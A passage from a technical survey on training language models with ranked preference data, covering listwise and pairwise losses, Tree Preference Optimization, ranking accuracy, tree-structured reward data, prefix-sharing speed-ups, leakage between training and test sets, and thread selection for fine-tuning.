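C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},
$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on the size limits. The error is a distance between estimated and true weights that gives more importance to directions in which the compared replies differ a lot. The bound for the full-ranking estimator has an extra factor of $K^2$, which would make it 16 times worse for four replies. Zhu and colleagues think this reflects a loose proof, not a real weakness.

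For large samples, however, their result favors the full-ranking estimate. As $n$ grows, both estimates become approximately normally distributed around the true value, and the full-ranking estimate varies less. They confirmed this in simulations with three random features, rankings of four or nine items, and 10 to 500 samples. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine items.

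How much smaller is easy to calculate in one special case, when all $K$ replies have the same true score. Splitting into pairs then multiplies the variance by

$$
\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K.
$$

The ratio is 1.04 for three replies, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine, and it never exceeds 4/3. A developer who splits rankings of four replies into pairs would need about 6% more rankings to compensate. The ratio is different when the true scores are unequal, but using all pairs probably loses little statistical efficiency for reply sets as small as those in most conversation trees. The estimators are identical for two replies, so the choice between them makes no difference for late OpenAssistant trees.

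In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues show that choosing the reply with the highest estimated score can go badly even when a reward model's weights converge in this sense. In their example with four possible replies, the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons there are, because the data rarely covers some of the replies. This problem matters more than a few percent of variance. A *pessimistic* rule, which lowers the score of poorly covered replies, fixes it, but a listwise loss does not.

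### Theory and practice since 2023

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies the search for a nearly best item among many. It proves that seeing the order of the top $m$ items in each set, rather than only the winner, can cut the number of queries by a factor of $m$. In that setting, a project that asks annotators only for their favourite reply loses much of the benefit of showing them several.

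Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, get a similar saving in a different way. Their algorithm puts several copies of the same two items, A and B, into a single query and takes $K/2$ non-overlapping pairs from the ranking. These comparisons are independent under Plackett–Luce. They question the result because a real person is unlikely to judge each copy of A and B afresh, so the saving may come from the Plackett–Luce model and not from how people rank.

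Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier bounds for learning from full rankings fail to improve as rankings get longer and sometimes get worse. They prove that efficiency does rise with the number of options ranked, which they believe is the first such result for reinforcement learning from rankings. However, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, summarize Lee and colleagues' experiments as showing that splitting the rankings into pairs performed better than the Plackett–Luce method and took less computation.

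Katkuri and colleagues also compared the Plackett–Luce loss with the all-pairs loss, using a simulated robot arm instead of dialogue. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that reads images, ranked three, four or five camera frames at a time by how far the task had progressed. A reward model learned from those rankings with one of the two losses, and the arm then trained on the reward model's scores. Both versions used the same number and size of rankings. The test covered three tasks, and each setting ran five times with different random starting points.

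Splitting rankings into pairs gave the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference was with rankings of five, where the arm pressed a button in 26% of trials with Plackett–Luce and 7% with pairs. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Success rates varied widely between runs, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for either loss but not a moderate one.

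Splitting rankings into pairs can do more harm when the rankings are incomplete, as the work on rank breaking found. Katkuri and colleagues also cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that small changes in almost unanimous preferences can greatly alter both models' predictions for other comparisons, though Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry.

### Listwise DPO

The same likelihood can train the language model directly. DPO replaces a reply's reward with $\beta\Delta(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the reply's log-probability since the reference model. In the Plackett–Luce formula, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $e^{\beta \log Z(x)}$. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out, the factor cancels at every stage, which leaves

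$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta \Delta(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta \Delta(y_j)}}.
$$

With two replies, this loss is ordinary DPO. Just as with pairs, the cancellation works only if the replies share a prefix, so a developer can put E, F and G into one list but can't add J and K.

In the earlier DPO example, the changes multiplied by $\beta$ were +0.2 for E and −0.3 for F. Suppose G's is −0.1. The probability of choosing E first is 0.426. The probability of then choosing F over G is 0.450, which is below one half because the model currently ranks G above F. The full ranking E, F, G therefore has probability 0.192, and the loss is 1.65, down from 1.79 at the start of training.

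The gradient pushes E up, G down and F slightly up, because the upward push on F from its comparison with G is larger than the downward push from its comparison with E. The all-pairs loss would also push F up here, but training on the best reply against the rest would only push it down. As with ordinary DPO, all the replies can become less probable together without affecting the loss.

Many annotators rank only the top of a list. *Beyond Pairwise* handles this by stopping the sum after $k$ choices. Unranked replies stay in the denominators as options that lost, but the loss does not depend on their order. If annotators only picked a favourite of four, the sum has a single term, the probability of choosing that reply from the four.

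The paper also derives a loss from a different model of rankings, the Mallows model, in which the probability of an order depends on its distance from a central ranking and not on the sizes of the score gaps. Each badly misordered pair adds a limited amount to this loss, whereas the DPO penalty keeps growing with the size of the mistake. The Mallows loss should therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels. It did well in the paper's experiments with both pairs and longer rankings.

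*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* accounts for label errors by treating the recorded order as uncertain, while keeping the Plackett–Luce loss. Earlier robust versions of DPO mostly allowed for errors in pairs or prompts.

### Other ranking losses for language models

Developers tried ranking losses on language models soon after InstructGPT. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes one such loss, RRHF (Yuan et al., 2023), which penalises a model when the likelihoods it gives to replies disagree with their ranking. RRHF compares the likelihoods themselves, whereas DPO compares their changes from a reference model.

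PRO (Song and colleagues, 2024) adopted the Plackett–Luce likelihood, with the language model itself assigning the scores. LiPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) borrowed from research on search engines, where a mistake near the top of a results page matters more than one near the bottom. *Follow the Winners* (2026) explains that LiPO weights each pair by its contribution to a measure of overall ranking quality, an idea from an older algorithm, LambdaRank.

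Recent work has concentrated on ties and partial orders, which merged human rankings often contain. Suppose annotators rank E and F equal, both above G, and the scores are again 2, 1 and 0. One approach adds the Plackett–Luce probabilities of the orders consistent with this ranking, E > F > G and F > E > G, for a total of 0.702. This sum can have many terms when many responses are tied. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that a method called Mult-DPO uses a simpler upper bound on the corresponding loss.

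GraphDPO, introduced in *Beyond Pairs* (2026), draws an arrow from each reply to every reply it beats and trains the model to prefer each reply to all those below it. In the example, E and F should both beat G, but they are not compared with each other. The paper states that the resulting loss is not a normalised likelihood over rankings. Like the all-pairs loss, it is a practical substitute for one.

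### Tree Preference Optimization

Tree Preference Optimization, from *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024), is the ranking loss whose name comes closest to this subject, but its trees represent mathematical solutions rather than conversations. Each node is a step in a solution, and each path is a complete solution with no user turns between steps.

The team started from 10,795 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They cut the correct solution off at various intermediate steps and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct finish it, which produced eight more solutions per problem. ChatGPT then rated all ten from −100 to 100, with the correct solution as a reference, and the rankings come from these scores rather than from human judgments.

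All ten solutions answer the same prompt, so TPO can rank them in one list regardless of where they branched off. In a conversation tree, paths that separate early also contain different user messages, which a loss on whole branches has to account for.

TPO's loss goes through every pair in which solution $i$ has a higher rating than solution $j$, and multiplies the usual DPO term by a weight:

$$
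\lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big| \, \big|d(p_i) - d(p_j)\big|, \qquad d(p) = \frac{1}{\log(1+p)}.
$$

Here $v$ is the rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the solution's position when the model in training orders the list by its own DPO rewards. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in ratings, and the second to pairs that involve the top of the list. For the same rating gap, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets about 31 times the weight of a pair in positions 9 and 10. The weights change during training as the model's order changes.

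The other new element, *adaptive step reward*, changes how TPO measures the reward gap between two solutions. DPO's gap is a sum over steps, and any steps the solutions share cancel, just as a shared prefix does. TPO multiplies each step's contribution by one plus the similarity between the two solutions' steps at that position, measured as the cosine between their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the steps' meaning.

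Suppose two solutions share their first step. Their second steps have a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, and their third steps have a similarity of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2. The ordinary total is 0.5. The adjusted total is 1.9 × 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.2, or 0.81.

The formula gives the most weight to the steps that are most alike in the two solutions. This could make sense in mathematics, where a wrong step may differ from the right one by a single sign, but it may seem backwards for a method meant to find the steps that matter. The method also assumes that both solutions have the same number of steps, so that each step has a counterpart.

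### TPO's results

Liao and colleagues compared TPO with three versions of DPO that used different pairs from the same lists. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Training | Pairs per problem | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.2 | 69.5 |
| DPO, one pair | 1 | 50.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO, neighbours | 9 | 51.6 | 72.1 |
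| DPO, best against the rest | 9 | 53.3 | 72.7 |
| TPO | up to 45 | 54.4 | 73.4 |

TPO had the best average result with both models. But pairing the best solution with each of the others, without TPO, closed two thirds of the gap between ordinary DPO and TPO on Qwen2 and about half on DeepSeekMath.

Neighbour pairs did badly in the RoleRM experiment on role play, but there were also fewer of them, which might have explained the result. In the middle rows, neighbours and best-against-the-rest both give nine pairs, and neighbours still do worse. The kind of pair therefore seems to matter, at least when ChatGPT rates mathematical solutions.

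In another experiment, the team compared losses on the same lists. The Plackett–Luce likelihood, under its older name ListMLE, averaged 51.6% on Qwen2 and 71.9% on DeepSeekMath, while an unweighted pairwise loss reached 53.3% and 72.7%. This is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts for large samples, though the theory's assumptions don't hold here. ChatGPT's ratings cluster at the high and low ends of the scale, so many solutions in a list are probably near-ties, but Plackett–Luce still treats their order as meaningful.

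That comparison has a problem. On Qwen2, the unweighted pairwise loss and DPO with best-against-the-rest pairs have the same figures to two decimal places on all four test sets. The two rows may report the same run, in which case it is unclear whether the paper tests an ordinary all-pairs loss.

The effect of each part of TPO is easier to judge. Removing the step adjustment lowered the average by 0.4 points on Qwen2 and 0.3 on DeepSeekMath. The adjustment's effect was small but statistically significant on every test set over 20 repeated runs. Removing the ranking loss lowered the average by 2.4 and 1.2 points, respectively. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions in the list.

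DPO's settings may have exaggerated TPO's lead. The main experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 or 0.01 improved both methods, and TPO stayed ahead. DPO did best when the losing solution had a middling rating. The model apparently learned little from very bad solutions and had trouble telling nearly correct ones from the winner.

Liao and colleagues credit the position weights with preventing DPO's tendency to make the preferred reply less likely. The formula gives no reason to expect this. The weights depend on ratings and positions, and the rest of the loss depends on differences between solutions, so lowering every solution's likelihood by the same factor would leave the loss unchanged.

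Training on maths had mixed effects on other tasks. With TPO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved from 62% to 70% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, but fell from 75% to 66% on HumanEval, a programming test. DPO also reduced the HumanEval score, to 68%. These experiments don't show how TPO would perform on human-ranked dialogue, where replies have no numbered steps and raters have no correct answer to refer to.

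### Whether trained models rank replies correctly

All these losses are meant to teach a model an order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked whether trained models learn one by measuring *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most models trained with RLHF or DPO, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

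This can happen even while the DPO loss falls, because DPO compares changes in log-probability, while ranking accuracy compares the log-probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model gives H a log-probability of −52 and I one of −40, perhaps because H is longer, and training moves them to −50 and −43. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47 and the DPO rewards are in the right order, but I is still about 1,100 times as likely as H. To make H more likely than I, training would have to bring the loss for this pair below 0.26.

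Even perfect training might not go that far. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the ideal result of either DPO or RLHF satisfies

$$
\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.
$$

If 75% of people prefer H, the last factor is $3^{10}$, which adds 11 to the difference in log-probability. The reference model's gap was 12, so the ideal model still assigns a higher probability to I. If 80% prefer H, the factor adds 13.9 and H becomes more likely. A model that optimizes the objective exactly can therefore have a ranking accuracy below 100%.

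Real models also fell far short of that ideal. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, four trained models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. With $\beta$ at the middle value of the range Chen and colleagues tried, perfect training would have given 93% to 99%. Preferred replies tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Adjusting for length raised the models' accuracies to 53% or 54%, but perfect training would then have given 73% to 98%.

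Much of the problem comes from the reference model, which usually had low ranking accuracy. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies did little to raise it, which makes sense because this training never compares them with the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues prove that even a mild ranking error in the reference model can be almost impossible for DPO to correct, and in their experiments DPO rarely corrected such errors.

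The finding also applies to longer lists in principle, since listwise DPO measures the same changes from the same reference model. RRHF is different because it directly penalises likelihoods that are in the wrong order. That doesn't necessarily make it better, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose with the *win rate* (how often judges prefer the model's own replies to another model's), but the two moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference. A model can learn to write better replies even if the probabilities it gives to the replies in its training data are still in the wrong order.

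## Effects of shared prefixes on reward models and computing cost

The texts in a ranked tree overlap whichever loss a developer chooses, because siblings share a prefix and some replies reappear in later prefixes. This overlap may change how much a reward model learns from each label. It certainly changes how much computation training needs, and it makes a test set easy to contaminate.

### A theory of tree-structured preference data

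Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, asked whether a reward model learns more from pairs of answers that share their opening sentences than from the same number of pairs of independent answers. Their trees branch inside a single answer. The prompt is the root, each node adds a sentence or so, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete answer, so two answers can begin with the same sentences and end differently. In the baseline, the language model writes every answer from scratch.

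The theory treats reward modelling as inference on a graph:

1. Every possible answer to a prompt is a point.
2. Each human comparison links two points, and gives a noisy measurement of the difference between their rewards.
3. Similarity also links points. A pretrained model already represents paraphrases alike, so what it learns about one answer carries over to the other, with some uncertainty.
4. To estimate the reward difference between any two answers, the model follows a path of links. The variances of the links add up along the path.
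5. The *inference distance* between two answers is the variance of the best path. Its average over all pairs of answers measures how uncertain the reward model is.

Suppose nobody has compared answers S and T, but S resembles U, T resembles V, and someone has compared U with V. If each similarity link has a variance of 2 and the comparison has a variance of 1, the distance from S to T is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Comparing answers more closely related to S and T would reduce this distance.

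The outcome depends on how varied the possible answers are. Qiu and colleagues divide all answers into $M$ clusters of similar size and consider how fast the average distance within a cluster falls as $M$ grows. In the most diverse tasks it falls like $M^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. In less diverse tasks it falls more slowly. For $n$ comparisons, the results are:

| Distance within clusters | Few labels | Many labels |
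|---|---|---|
| Falls like $M^{-\alpha}$ | Trees win by a factor of $(\log n)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log n$ | Independent answers win by a factor of $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$ |
| Falls like $(\log M)^{-\alpha}$ | Tie | Tie |
| Falls more slowly still | Tie | Tie |

The technical condition is that similarity links stay uncertain compared with the noise in a human judgment, which the paper interprets as having few labels. Under this condition, a path between two answers has to make several hops. With independent answers, each comparison ends at a random point in a cluster, and the path must cross the cluster to reach the next comparison. In a tree, answers on the same branch are variants of one another, so crossing the cluster adds little uncertainty. But the branches cover the space of answers less evenly. Once labels are plentiful and crossing a cluster adds almost no uncertainty, coverage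 matters more, and independent answers work better.

The predicted advantage is small at realistic sizes. With 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the formulas give trees an advantage by a factor of 1.4 when labels are scarce, and independent answers an advantage by a factor of 2.5 when labels are plentiful. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the factor for trees with scarce labels drops to 0.55, so independent answers would be better in both cases unless $n$ were extremely large. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they only indicate how slowly logarithms grow.

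Qiu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the uncertainty, but a smaller upper bound for trees doesn't prove that trees have lower uncertainty. The theory also considers a single prompt with a growing number of comparisons, whereas real datasets spread their labels over many prompts. It is better read as an explanation of why trees might help than as a prediction.

### The experiment with 20,000 pairs

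Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks: conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, grade-school maths problems from GSM-8K, and summaries of dialogues from DialogSum. They built about 20,000 pairs for each task and method, which GPT-4 labelled in place of people. The answer trees were binary with a maximum depth of three, so a prompt had at most eight answers.

They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. GPT-4 then judged the resulting models' answers to new prompts. The table gives win rates.

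| Task | Independent answers against starting model | Trees against starting model | Trees against independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Maths | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a reward model that had picked up GPT-4's quirks could have scored well. The maths problems provide a check because they have known answers. Accuracy rose from 36% for the starting model to 43% with the independent-answer reward model and 51% with the tree-based one. In the training data, the independent answers were correct slightly more often than the tree answers, so the tree's advantage did not come from better answers.

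In a second test, the language model wrote between 4 and 512 answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. Results kept improving with more answers under the tree-based reward model but barely changed under the baseline, which suggests that the baseline could not distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

Shared openings also gave annotators less to read, since they could skip the common part. The remaining text was 26% shorter than the independent answers in the conversation task, 25% shorter in maths, and less than 1% shorter in dialogue summaries. These differences partly reflect the length of the full answers. Including their openings, the tree answers were 15% shorter than the independent ones in conversation and 13% shorter in maths, but 16% longer in dialogue summaries.

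Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also differed. It was fixed at 1.2 for independent answers, while for trees it started at 1.4 and fell by 0.2 per level, with a small bonus to keep siblings different. When GPT-4 compared two tree answers, it saw their shared opening as context and judged only the parts that differed, which may have made its labels more consistent. The experiment therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree structure.

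An ablation tested whether comparisons could include incomplete answers, meaning paths that stop at an inner node. In one version, half the pairs contained two complete answers, a quarter contained one complete and one incomplete answer, and a quarter contained two incomplete answers. In another, each kind of pair made up a third. The reward model trained only on complete answers did best.

### What carries over to conversation trees

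The trees in Qiu and colleagues' work have no user turns between branches. Qiu and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work, and note that chat interfaces already create branching conversations when a user edits an earlier message. They hope to collect comparisons between arbitrary points in such trees.

Ordinary sibling replies are closer to the baseline than to the tree method. In the example tree, E, F and G share the conversation before them, as the baseline answers did, but their writers composed them separately. To copy the tree method, a developer would have to generate several versions of E that begin with the same text and then diverge.

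The graph is still useful for understanding a conversation tree. Comparisons connect replies within each comparison set, but only similarity connects one set to another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) takes a different approach and reaches a related conclusion, that a reward model learns efficiently when one reply beats the other by a clear margin and the comparisons connect the replies well. The paper's guarantee that Bradley–Terry training recovers the true preferences applies only to the kinds of pairs that the data compares, which in a ranked tree are siblings.

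One remedy is to compare replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with two datasets, six base models and three ways of training a reward model. An existing reward model, rather than human annotators, labeled the preferences. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when the replies to each prompt were similar, which the experiment arranged by picking the two middle-ranked replies out of ten.

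That seems to conflict with the result for shared openings, which make answers more alike. The experiments differ in too many ways to resolve this, but replies to a single prompt probably need enough variety for either design to work. Cross-prompt comparisons also have practical limits, since a person may struggle to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good proof, and DPO needs both replies to have the same prefix. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) describes a simpler trade-off for developers with a fixed annotation budget, who can label either more prompts or more replies to each prompt.

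### Computing a shared prefix once

The computing benefit of shared prefixes is easier to establish. A standard DPO program feeds the model two sequences per pair, the prefix with the preferred reply and the prefix with the rejected one, so it processes the prefix twice. Processing it again is redundant because the model's internal values for a token depend only on that token and those before it, so the prefix's values are the same whichever reply follows.

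Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, avoid processing the shared prefix twice by putting the prefix, the preferred reply and the rejected reply into one sequence. They change the *attention mask*, which determines the earlier tokens each token can use, so that tokens in the rejected reply can't use those in the preferred one. They also number the rejected reply's tokens as if they came directly after the prefix. The log-probabilities are then the same as when each reply is in a separate sequence with its own copy of the prefix.

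If the prefix has $p$ tokens and each reply has $c$, the ordinary method processes $2(p+c)$ tokens and the new one $p+2c$. When time is proportional to tokens, the speed-up is

$$
\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}.
$$

It is 1.33 when the prefix and the reply are equally long, and approaches 2 as the prefix gets longer.

A whole tree offers larger savings, because its comparison sets share prefixes with one another as well. Suppose that every user message in the example tree has 50 tokens and every assistant reply has 200. The tree then contains 4 user messages and 11 replies, or 2,400 tokens in all. The number of tokens the model has to process in one pass over the 11 pairs depends on how the developer arranges them:

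| Arrangement | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Two full sequences for every pair | 8,500 |
| Shared prefix within each pair | 6,450 |
| Each reply once, with its own copy of the prefix | 5,000 |
| Shared prefix within each comparison set | 3,400 |
| Whole tree, each message once | 2,400 |

The third row is InstructGPT's grouped batching. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) calls the ratio of total tokens to unique tokens the compression rate. Here it is 8,500/2,400, or about 3.5. A nine-message tree of the kind OpenAssistant's late settings produced has only three pairs and, with the same message lengths, a compression rate of 1.9.

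### Measured speed-ups

Wang and Hegde timed DPO training on six preference datasets, using one machine with eight H100 chips. The ideal values below come from applying their formula to each dataset's median ratio of prefix length to reply length. *Packing* means filling each training sequence with several examples to waste less space.

| Dataset | Prefix ÷ reply | Ideal | Measured | Measured, both methods packed |
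|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (multi-turn chat) | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF (multi-turn chat) | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO (maths) | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| TLDR (summaries) | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Tulu-Helpsteer (single-turn chat) | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| UltraFeedback (single-turn chat) | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Without packing, prefix sharing saved little time on short texts because fixed overheads took up much of the time. The median HH-RLHF example had 186 tokens. Prefix sharing also needs attention software that accepts unusual masks, which was slower than the software used for the ordinary method.

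*Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to whole trees. The method orders each tree's tokens depth-first, finishing each branch before starting the next, and lets each token attend only to its ancestors. Reusing a prefix is harder in training than in text generation because each branch contributes its own gradients to the shared tokens, so the method adds these gradients together. In supervised fine-tuning, it also weights each token's loss by the share of paths that pass through it, which gives the same gradient as training on every path separately.

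In one example, a tree of 83,000 unique tokens would take 164,000 if every path were written out, so the largest possible speed-up is about 2 times. Records of AI agents working on software tasks had much more overlap, which raised the limit to 6.5 times. The measured speed-up was 6.3 times with a 32-billion-parameter model and 6.2 times with a 30-billion-parameter model of a different design.

Papers on other systems report similar or larger gains. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports training up to 40 times faster. Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *psRL*, measured up to 5.2 times the throughput of existing systems. These figures come from agents whose training examples repeat long histories. When Yu and colleagues turned every step of a task into a separate example, 94.5% of the prefix tokens in one benchmark also appeared in other examples, compared with 12% when they used one example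 per complete task. Human-ranked conversations have shorter histories and fewer steps, so 1.9 or 3.5 times is a more realistic ceiling for them than 40 times.

Preference losses need one more step than supervised fine-tuning because the DPO loss depends on the total log-probabilities of two replies and can't be computed by adding up a separate loss for each token. MiniMax's system splits the tree into separate examples after the forward pass and computes the loss for each, which should also work for DPO. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) does something similar for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled replies to one prompt. It processes the prompt once instead of once per reply, which gives the same gradients and uses less memory.

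Large trees are hard to schedule because they may not fit in memory, and splitting one between chips can mean recomputing a prefix or leaving some chips idle. Some newer models replace part of their attention with a running summary of the text so far. Before starting a new branch, the program must restore the summary from the branching point, because the latest one includes the branch it just finished. *HARTS* (2026) describes this as a weakness of several earlier systems and is designed for such models.

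### Keeping whole trees on one side of the split

Developers hold back part of their data to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. When the data comes from ranked conversation trees, they should assign each whole tree to either the training set or the test set, because randomly splitting the pairs would put parts of the same tree in both.

If a developer randomly puts 90% of pairs in the training set and A > D falls in the test set, the reward model will almost certainly have trained on another pair in which A wins or D loses. Four other pairs from the same comparison set contain A or D, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is one in 10,000. If the training set contains both A > B and B > D, together they imply A > D.

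Prefixes can also leak information. Supervised fine-tuning on the thread that ends at H can train the model to write A, which inflates its score on a test of whether it prefers A to B. The problem is worse where annotators continued from the reply they chose, because a reply's appearance in a later prefix then shows that it was preferred.

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) describes how randomly shuffling a dataset can place near-identical examples on both sides of a split. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (2022) found that 23% of test examples in the DailyDialog dataset, and 34% in OpenSubtitles, were identical to training examples. These duplicates heavily inflated scores that measure word overlap with a reference reply.

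Leakage doesn't always raise a score. In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the next *dialogue act*, such as a question or a confirmation. They deliberately added to the training data the labelled example that came just before a test example. A simple word-based classifier improved when the next act repeated the previous one and got worse when the act changed. A fine-tuned language model showed no detectable effect. When two larger models received these preceding examples in their prompts, overall accuracy changed by at most 0.05, because gains and losses largely cancelled. An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that a train-test split is free of leakage.

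Amini and colleagues advise splitting data by dialogue before cutting dialogues into examples. Of the 78 studies they reviewed, 4 had split at the level of individual examples and 22 didn't clearly state their method. Their evidence comes from dialogue acts, not preferences, but the rule is easy to apply to a ranked tree. In OpenAssistant's flat table, a developer can follow the parent identifiers from any message up to its opening prompt and assign the split there. Trees with the same or nearly the same opening prompt should go in the same split.

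Test pairs from the same tree also provide overlapping evidence, so treating every pair as independent would make a test score's error margin too narrow. A developer who wants to estimate that margin should resample whole trees, as Amini and colleagues did with whole dialogues in one of their datasets.

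## Choosing threads for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains on whole conversations rather than preference pairs, so a developer first has to cut each tree into threads. This means choosing how many of the ranked replies to keep at each point, and which replies in a thread to train on.

### Extracting threads

The strictest rule keeps only the top-ranked reply at each turn:

1. Start at the opening prompt.
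2. Add the reply that ranks first among its siblings.
3. If that reply has a follow-up from the user, and the follow-up has replies of its own, add the follow-up and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, so that the thread ends on an assistant reply.

In the example tree, this gives the single thread A–E–H, with the user's messages in between. A looser rule keeps the top $k$ replies at each point and follows every path through them. With $k = 2$, the threads are A–E–H, A–E–I, A–F, B–J and B–K. The loosest rule exports every path.

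| Rule | Threads | Distinct replies | Reply-level losses | Times A appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top reply only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Top two | 5 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Top three | 7 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| Every path | 8 | 11 | 16 | 4 |

A *reply-level loss* here is the loss on one reply in one thread, so a reply that appears in three threads counts three times.

OpenAssistant's guide to its data files, *oasst data*, describes a loader that reads all threads ending in assistant replies. The version in *Add data loader for HF oasst1*, by grgau, Pitters and Köpf, has an optional setting to keep only the top $k$ replies, which is off by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025) has no such setting and exports every path regardless of rank. Both programs put each tree entirely in the training or validation set, which prevents leakage between threads of the same tree.

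Late in data collection, OpenAssistant limited each message to two replies, so keeping the top two replies to each message removes nothing from trees built under that limit. This setting filters only the trees that volunteers built under looser limits.

### Masking the user's messages

Developers normally mask the user's messages, as Kilcher and colleagues did, but some have left them in. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to fine-tune large models with much less memory, trained its chat models on whole OpenAssistant conversations. The paper tested masking on four other datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the responses alone improved the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for every dataset and raised the average from 37.5% to 38.6%. The paper did not test how masking affects chat quality.

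Masking matters more when a tree gives several threads, because they all contain the opening prompt. If we keep the top two replies in the example tree, an unmasked loss would train on that prompt five times, more often than on any reply. Masking also makes it harmless for a thread to end on an unanswered user message, as some threads in NVIDIA's export can.

### When the best reply has no continuation

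The strict rule stops early if nobody continued the top-ranked reply. If volunteers had written a follow-up to B but not to A, the top-ranked thread would contain only the prompt and A, leaving out J even though it ranked first in its own comparison. OpenAssistant's trees can have this shape because a reply didn't need a high rank to get a follow-up.

One solution is to split the thread into two training examples. The first is short, with just the prompt and A. The second contains the prompt, B, the follow-up and J, with the loss applied only to J. This trains the model to continue after a second-best reply without training it to write that reply. It also provides some of the recovery examples that are scarce in datasets where annotators always continued from the top-ranked reply.

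A developer shouldn't assume a reply is better because the conversation continues from it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a reward model trained on pairs from OpenAssistant's trees, in which the preferred reply is the one the conversation continues from and the rejected reply is one of its siblings. In the thread that ends at J, this rule could mark B as better than A, although the volunteers ranked A above B. The rule is reliable only if annotators continued from the reply they preferred.

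### Duplicated replies

When we keep the top two replies, A appears in three threads, B and E appear in two each, and the other five replies appear once, which makes 12 losses for 8 replies. A has the same prefix in all three threads, so its loss is also the same. If the threads are in one batch, A has three times the weight of F. If they are in different batches, A contributes to three separate updates, much like the repetition that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

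A gets this extra weight because volunteers wrote more replies further down its branch, not because it is a good reply. The effect grows quickly with depth. If every user message has two assistant replies and every assistant reply has one follow-up, a tree with $d$ assistant turns gives $2^d$ threads. Each first-turn reply appears in $2^{d-1}$ of them, which is 2 threads for two turns and 16 for five.

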